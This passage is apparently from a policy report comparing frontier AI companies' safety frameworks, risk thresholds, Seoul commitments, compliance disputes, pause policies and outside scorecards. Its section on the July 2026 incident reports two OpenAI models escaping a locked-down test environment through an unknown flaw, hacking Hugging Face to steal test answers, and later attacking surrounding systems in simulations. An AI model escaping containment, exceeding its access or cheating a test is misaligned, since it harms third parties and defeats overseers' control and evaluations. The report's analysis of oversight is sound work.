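The fixed comparison with 2021 is a strength of this threshold. Amazon, by contrast, asks whether a model provides "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research and tools. If those tools include rival AI models, the threshold rises every time a competitor releases a better one, and a series of companies could each add a little help without any of them crossing it. Google DeepMind also avoids this problem by leaving generative AI out of its baseline.

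But Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which nobody can observe directly. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so the company has to estimate:

added expected harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without generative AI

Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The attack would become twice as likely, but the model would add only ten expected deaths a year. The definition gives no figure for "severe scale", so two analysts could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind says it identifies its capability levels through "ongoing analysis", but the Future of Life Institute (2025) pointed out that the framework leaves out the details.

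xAI's threshold is the only one of these with a number, and at first sight it is the easiest to check. However, the questions come from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so an outsider cannot simply repeat the test. The number also measures how often the model answers, which is a matter of safeguards, and gives no indication of how much it knows. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it refused nearly every question. Even then, someone who put twenty restricted questions to a model just under the limit could expect about one answer.

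A precise threshold can still be lenient. For loss of control, xAI uses the MASK test, which compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie. xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent for deployment. Anyone with the results could check whether a model meets this threshold, but a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass.

Meta's first framework had the opposite problem. It stated the consequences clearly but not what would trigger them. Meta would release a model at "moderate" risk, withhold it at "high" risk, and stop development at "critical" risk. To be rated "critical", however, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta could have argued that a dangerous model did not qualify because a rival's model offered the same help.

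Some of this vagueness can be reasonably defended. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science of risk assessment is still developing. A company that set a fixed score today might find next year that the test was too easy or measured the wrong skill. But flexibility is most useful to the company when a threshold is about to delay a release, which is also when outsiders most need to know what it promised.

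Companies could keep most of the flexibility and still be easier to check. A framework could pair a general description of the danger with a named test and a threshold score. Reaching that score would trigger stronger safeguards, which would stay in place until the company showed they were unnecessary. Companies already run suitable tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used uplift trials, a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, and tests of automated pathogen acquisition. Some of the test material would have to stay secret, because a list of dangerous questions is a risk, but a government institute could hold it and confirm the scores.

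### The governments' shared thresholds

The Seoul ministers aimed to propose shared thresholds to complement the companies' own. The countries that signed up to this aim in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include all four hosts chosen since Seoul: France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. France and India could have put shared thresholds on the agenda of their own summits.

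Neither summit's declaration contains a joint proposal, even though the New Delhi summit took place a year after the target date. Officials may have discussed thresholds in private, and the Seoul wording was loose enough that no government strictly violated it.

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published recommendations for governments on risk thresholds. It quoted the ministers' wording and observed that many urgent AI governance problems remained unaddressed or lacked coordination, despite general agreement on their importance.

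*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which uses China as its main case, proposes making thresholds part of emergency planning. It recommends that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would trigger a heightened response, and what security measures would follow. They would then repeat the tests at set intervals to provide a running indicator of catastrophic risk. This is close to what the Seoul companies promised to do individually, but under the proposal a government would also know beforehand what a given result meant and could prepare its own response.

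China did not sign the Seoul statement but has taken some steps of its own toward defining risk thresholds. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on grading AI risks, and the committee writes in the preface that people should watch whether AI could develop beyond their ability to predict and control it. The framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators or escape from isolated test environments. But Antipov notes that it sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models, so Z.ai could not adopt a national limit in place of its own.

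California has come closest of any government to defining severe risk. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The EU's Code requires measurable levels of risk, but companies choose those levels themselves.

Shared thresholds have become more important since some companies began to discuss pausing together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that none of the proposals defines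 what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end. Companies that use different baselines for biological risk would struggle to agree on that trigger.

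## Whether companies follow the frameworks they published

Companies can fall short of a safety framework by acting against it, by rewriting it before it constrains them, or by disclosing so little that outsiders cannot tell whether they followed it. Critics have accused Google, xAI and OpenAI of breaking their promises, but the wording was often loose enough to give the company a defence. The evidence of rewriting is clearer, because in February 2026 Anthropic openly gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Independent reviewers could settle some of these disputes, but few companies have promised to hire any.

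### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping those promises and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

The relevant promise, point VII of the Seoul text, covers public transparency and sets no deadline. Point I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment, but not to publish the results by that time. Google's late report is therefore weak evidence of a breach, although the delay left the public unable to check the company's testing during the model's first weeks of use.

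xAI missed a date that it had set itself. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised a revised version within three months, but xAI took more than six. xAI also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only in August. At the time of that release xAI had only a draft framework, so critics had no finished rules to hold it to.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

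OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High as a precaution.

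OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two danger levels, High and, above it, Critical. When a model is High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

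*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the allegation and called its own wording ambiguous. The company said the duty applies only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in the model.

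The two sides could disagree because of how the framework is laid out. OpenAI put its rules in a table with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that could get around the company's monitoring. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy. The critics have the better case on the plain wording, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. But OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can escape its restrictions is most dangerous if it can also act alone for a long time.

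The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have clarified the rule before releasing the model but published its interpretation only in the accompanying safety report. It used that interpretation to exempt itself, relying on indirect tests of long-range autonomy and admitting that it had no definitive one. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

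### Whether a hacking incident crossed the Critical threshold

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

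The framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical if it satisfies either of two definitions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

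Several safety advocates, including Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, argued that the break-in met this standard (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Johnston conceded that the flaws might not have been severe enough for the first definition. His doubt does not affect the second definition, although OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was new or the target well protected.

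OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold at the time. On 7 August it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not name the unreleased model, which was more capable than Sol and so more likely to be Critical.

The incident also revived the Codex dispute. These models had reportedly run on their own for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition of long-range autonomy, so Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI's later statements partly support him. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later added that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the test environment lacked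 them. Whether this broke the framework depends on whether a test run counts as "large-scale internal deployment".

### Astra and the first use of a halt clause

OpenAI soon had to apply the Critical rules to another model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

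OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirms that it later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

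This is the best evidence so far that a company will act on a halt commitment. OpenAI disclosed an unwelcome result within a day of reaching it, delayed a leading model and committed substantial resources. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some safety results were also encouraging. In a simulated test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

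But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and continued training and evaluation that met the new requirements. OpenAI can argue that the wording allows this, because the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards, and it announced stricter controls on the same day as the possible Critical rating. The halt could then end almost immediately. A stricter reading would require a complete stop until OpenAI had published a full Critical standard.

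The 2025 framework did not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it was still revising the document when Astra became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the rewrite in August, and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI therefore set the standard while applying it, and then decided for itself that Astra had passed. Outside testers may examine the model, but under the framework an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

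### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known halt commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the name of its safety framework. From the first version in 2023 to version 2.2 in May 2025, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a set of narrower promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes both the old approach and the new one:

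| | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic will hold back | Whenever it lacks adequate safeguards | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
| What it promises to achieve | An acceptable level of risk from its own models, whatever others do | Its own plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry as a whole |
| How it defines future safeguards | Lists of required controls | A strong argument that the risk is under control |

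Anthropic will delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

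Neither promise commits Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is level with it or ahead, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty will usually favour continuing over pausing.

Some of Anthropic's commitments remain fixed. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, or better ones, regardless of what its rivals do, and will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve that report. The latest version found, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and still has an appendix of commitments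 related to competitors, according to Anthropic's contents page.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if one paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

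The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop others from building a dangerous model. But it depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing. Every other leading developer can also make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. The Seoul pledge partly addressed this problem, since sixteen companies made the same promise together, but it was a weak answer because Anthropic was one of the few signatories that had published conditions for a full halt.

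Anthropic's other reason is that it now understands the risks better. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and concluded that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. This is a good reason to replace a list of controls with a more flexible standard, but it does not explain why the standard should apply only when competitors behave in a certain way.

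The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Strictly, the company changed its policy rather than violating it, and it published the new text with its reasons. That is more honest than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it in practice. But a halt commitment is meant to bind a company when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment because it expected that to happen. Downs and colleagues would predict this outcome for a demanding promise without enforcement.

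### Restraint that depends on competitors

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. It had said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it added an exception for cases where a rival had already released a comparable model, Fortune (2025) reported. The exception is narrower than this summary suggests, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

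Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless all the leading developers use them. This clause leaves Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause leaves OpenAI, because it includes no minimum that the company promises to meet.

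Meta's first framework gave the company similar leeway through its "uniquely enable" condition for critical risk. Meta also promised to prevent theft of dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". If "commercially practicable" means that Meta can skip a safeguard because it costs too much, the promise adds little to what the company would do anyway.

Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary frameworks from their legal ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A halt commitment that appears only in the voluntary document may be harder to enforce in court.

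### Whether the revised promises satisfy the Seoul text

Anthropic and OpenAI published their changes and the reasons for them, as the Seoul text asks of signatories that revise their approach. The permission to revise probably does not extend to the halt commitment in point IV, which makes no exception for rivals' actions.

A company can use point II to avoid this by choosing a threshold that counts only the danger its model adds beyond that of rival models. OpenAI's clause comes close to doing this. It arguably satisfies the wording of the Seoul text, but it has the same weakness as Amazon's moving baseline for biological risk.

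Anthropic's version is harder to reconcile with point IV, partly because the company is more candid. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it then went ahead because a rival was less careful, it would be developing a model whose risks it did not consider contained. Anthropic could reply that its recommendations for the industry are not its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, but it would then have to say what those thresholds are. The revision did not itself break the Seoul promise, since the situation had not arisen, but it removed Anthropic's assurance that it would keep that promise.

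Google DeepMind's clause would also conflict with the Seoul text if Google DeepMind used it to continue with a model that exceeds the company's thresholds. Until then, the clause is a reservation that the original pledge did not contain.

### How an outside compliance review would work

In most of these disputes, critics had to argue from published documents while the company held the evidence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent organisation check whether a company follows its own framework. Such a review covers adherence, not adequacy, so a company with a weak framework could pass. They describe three versions:

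| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What they see | Public documents, organisation charts and similar material | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| How they judge | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
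| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens after a failure | No delay to the company's work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| When | At no fixed time | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

In the two stronger versions, selected parties such as a government could privately receive more detail than the public.

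Among the possible reviewers, the Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. A joint team would have both kinds of expertise, but its contracts would be more complicated and it would be less clear who was responsible for the result.

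The minimalist version of the review would have done little to resolve the Codex dispute, because the reviewer would have seen much the same documents as the Midas Project. A reviewer who could interview staff and inspect monitoring systems could have established which misalignment safeguards OpenAI was using, but not whether the framework required them. Turning the framework into a list of controls before the release would have helped more, because OpenAI would have had to decide then whether its duty to use the safeguards depended on the model's autonomy.

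### Costs and objections

The most serious objection is that reviewers could leak model weights, trade secrets or details of a company's security defences. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open, limiting each person's access and keeping sensitive papers in a secure room. They already accept similar risks in other audits, and reviewers may also find weaknesses the company missed.

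Reviews take money and staff time, which is a greater burden for small companies. They can also produce wrong results. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, and employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, legal trouble or a fall in the value of their pay. Anonymous reporting, whistleblower protections and choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services would help.

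Vague frameworks are harder to review, because a promise that fits almost any behaviour cannot be tested. OpenAI's High standard requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "super vague". Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with if-then commitments, which state what a company will do if a specified event occurs. Reviewers could also report that a promise is too unclear to assess, which would at least make the vagueness public.

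Reviewers compare a company's conduct with the current version of its framework, so even a thorough review would not catch a company that first rewrote the framework to allow that conduct. Anthropic, for example, could pass every year under version 3.0 without meeting the standard it set itself in 2023. A review would need to compare successive versions and list the commitments that the company had removed or weakened.

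### Which companies have agreed to a review

Homewood and colleagues name two companies that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by 2025: Anthropic and G42, the Emirati signatory. Anthropic repeated the promise in version 3.0 of its framework, which says it will pay an outside party roughly once a year to check its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time, but would not assess whether the report was right.

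Anthropic plans to cover that second question separately, by asking outside experts to comment publicly on its risk reports. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they will see almost everything it removes from the public version. The review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. OpenAI's framework provides for outsiders to test its models and safeguards when OpenAI thinks this is warranted, but not for a review of whether the company follows the framework as a whole.

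These documents show that two companies intended to commission a compliance review, but not that either has completed one. Until a company publishes the results, outsiders must rely mainly on its own reports, including its survey answers, and on incidents it cannot keep private.

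## How outside scorecards grade the companies, and what they found

Several outside groups have produced scorecards that grade the companies' policies and known conduct against stated criteria. A company's score can vary widely between them. OpenAI earned 83 per cent on one scorecard, 33 per cent on another and a C on a third, mostly because the groups measured different things and gave credit differently. The order of the companies varies much less, with Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top.

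### What each group grades

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories on the pledge itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, graded the text of the twelve frameworks that METR counts. The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly AI Safety Index grades companies as a whole. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded companies on an older pledge to the US government, but it matters here because it is the most explicit about how it turned a promise into tests.

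| Subject of the grades | Companies | Evidence | Scoring rule | Judges | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | 16 | Published policies, and conduct where known, in February 2025 | One letter | The watchdog group | Anthropic B−, six companies F |
| Text of safety frameworks | 12 | The frameworks alone, mostly versions from 2025 | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | SaferAI researchers | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
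| Company as a whole | 9 | Public sources and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators in six domains, one letter per domain | Seven outside reviewers | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |
| White House pledge | 16 | Companies' own public documents, up to 31 December 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | The study's four authors | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |

### Grades for the Seoul pledge itself

The Midas Project launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the frameworks were due. Nine days later it reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It also found all the risk thresholds vague, even those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy.

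The same sixteen companies look better in METR's count, which found that ten had published a policy by March. The two results are compatible because METR checked whether a policy existed, while the Midas Project checked whether it covered everything the company had promised. Meta, for example, had a policy but still fell short. Six companies received an F, and six of the original signatories are missing from METR's list, which suggests that the lowest grade went to companies that had delivered nothing suitable.

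The letter grades deserve less weight than the list of companies that fell short. Tyler Johnston, in *tylerjohnston's Shortform*, told readers not to take the grades too seriously and called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments and, where there was evidence, on their implementation. Because each grade combines the two, a company could get a C for a weak framework that it follows or for a strong one that it ignores.

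The Future of Life Institute also has an entry on the Seoul pledge among its 37 indicators. For the nine companies in the index, it reads as follows:

| Company | Seoul pledge | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta | Signed | Published and "substantially implemented" |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Signed | Published, implementation in progress |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Signed | Not published |
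| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Not signed | – |

This indicator reliably measures only delivery, though the institute describes it as a measure of adherence. The entries for Anthropic and Meta use the same wording, and each cites the company's own answer to the institute's survey. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have implemented less of their frameworks or answered more cautiously. xAI did not return the survey.

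The indicator also has little influence on the final grade. It is one of ten in the information-sharing domain, which counts for a sixth of the total. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, breaking the Seoul pledge would affect one sixtieth of a company's grade. Most of the index's information about Seoul comes from its domain on safety frameworks.

### Grades for the text of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their standard, which they call aspirational, from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance that have managed severe risks for decades. They divided it into 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings and scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework that partially addresses a criterion, with few details, earns 25 per cent for it.

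One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. It could give a number of deaths for biological risk, a sum of money for cyberattacks, or a description of a scenario. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than optional ones ("we may consider"). One researcher made the first scores for three of the headings and another for the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

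| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
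| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Some gaps were common across the industry. No company scored 25 per cent or more for defining how much risk it will tolerate, and none scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk.

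The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, multiply it by that criterion's weight, and add up the results:

peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × highest score by any company)

Suppose there were only two criteria, weighted equally, and one company scored 75 and 0 per cent on them while another scored 0 and 50. Their averages would be 37.5 and 25 per cent, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5 per cent, because a third company could score 75 and 50 by adopting the stronger part of each framework.

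A framework that combined the strongest provisions companies have already written would score three times the median. That is a useful reply to a company that calls a stronger framework impractical, because at least one competitor has already written each provision. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. The combined framework would score lowest on risk analysis, probably because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

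The 54 per cent figure still makes the companies look somewhat better than they are. Where scorers were too generous to one company on a criterion, the ceiling includes that score and leaves out the lower ones. It also assumes that a company could combine provisions written for very different businesses. And it measures only the text of the provisions, so it can't show that any company has made them all work.

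The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its oldest ratings aren't comparable with the study's, because they used a different scale and covered more documents. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, from SaferAI, describes a scale with a top grade of more than 4 out of 5, applied to all of a company's public documents rather than just its framework.

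### How Wang and colleagues turned a pledge into tests

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Ten of these sixteen also signed the Seoul pledge at some point. The White House text is as loose as much of the Seoul text. It asks companies to protect children and advance privacy, for example, without saying what would be enough. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

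1. They cut the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the pledge.
2. They wrote a criterion for each indicator. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.
3. They collected the companies' own documents, using an AI search tool to find ones they had missed, and ignored leaks and news reports.
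4. Two authors independently gave every company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, with a source and a quotation to justify it. All four authors discussed the disagreements.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. Two people who decided each point by coin flip would agree on about 50 per cent, so the scorers' agreement was better than chance but limited. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the pledge.

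The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent, an even wider gap. Early signatories had slightly longer to publish documents, but both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledge fitted the first companies' existing business better. Downs and colleagues would also expect this of a promise that companies helped to choose.

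Security for model weights was one of the areas where companies scored worst, but their exact average is uncertain. The abstract gives 17 per cent, while the detailed results give 23 per cent. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, a data analytics company that is listed among the zero scores in the introduction but has full marks in the table of scores. The higher figure is consistent with the published overall mean of 53 per cent, which Wang and colleagues put at 54 per cent in the abstract of the conference version.

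Some points were easy to earn. Eight companies received all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures because they made no audio or image models. This added 13 percentage points to each of their scores. All sixteen companies received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

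Other points were hard to earn. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Salesforce had a reward programme for people who report security flaws, but it got no credit because it had not said the programme covered its AI systems.

The same method would also work for the Seoul pledge. Point II could be split into separate tests of whether a company sets thresholds, monitors how close its models come to them, and explains how it chose them. This would also show which promises are almost impossible to break, such as point VIII on the role of outsiders.

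### Grades for the company as a whole

The AI Safety Index covers much more than promises. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gather the evidence and send it to the reviewers, who each grade the domains that match their expertise. The reviewers are told what each letter grade means, but they decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

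Seven of the nine companies also appear in the index of July 2025, from the Future of Life Institute:

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
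| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

The numeric scores are more informative than the letter grades. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0, and the institute appears to round down. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but it missed the higher grade by only 0.02 points, a difference that one reviewer's opinion of one domain could have made. One passage of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+.

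These grades are also a poor guide to whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. Yet the institute found that all four had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Better testing or more disclosure can offset a withdrawn promise in a company's grade. The index has also gained indicators, so small changes in a grade may not reflect anything the company did.

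Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no company scoring above a D+. Anthropic led five of the six domains. In December 2025 it had led all six, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. But none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers considered. This is a serious gap because thresholds like OpenAI's for biological risk depend on how much a model helps a novice.

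The index also has an unusual safeguard against national bias. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation alongside the evidence, because Chinese developers answer to mandatory rules and publish fewer voluntary policies. This may help companies such as Z.ai, which got a D− for safety frameworks although it had not published one. Reviewers gave it some credit for its safety team and for signing safety commitments, including the Seoul promise it had not kept.

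### Why OpenAI scored 83 per cent, 33 per cent and a C

OpenAI ranked first of sixteen companies on the White House pledge, second of twelve on the text of its framework and second of nine in the index, though its scores differed greatly.

The standard for credit explains much of this. Wang and colleagues awarded a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points. A company that wrote a few relevant but thin sentences about every required practice, just enough to meet the minimum, would score 100 per cent under a yes-or-no system but could score 25 per cent on SaferAI's scale.

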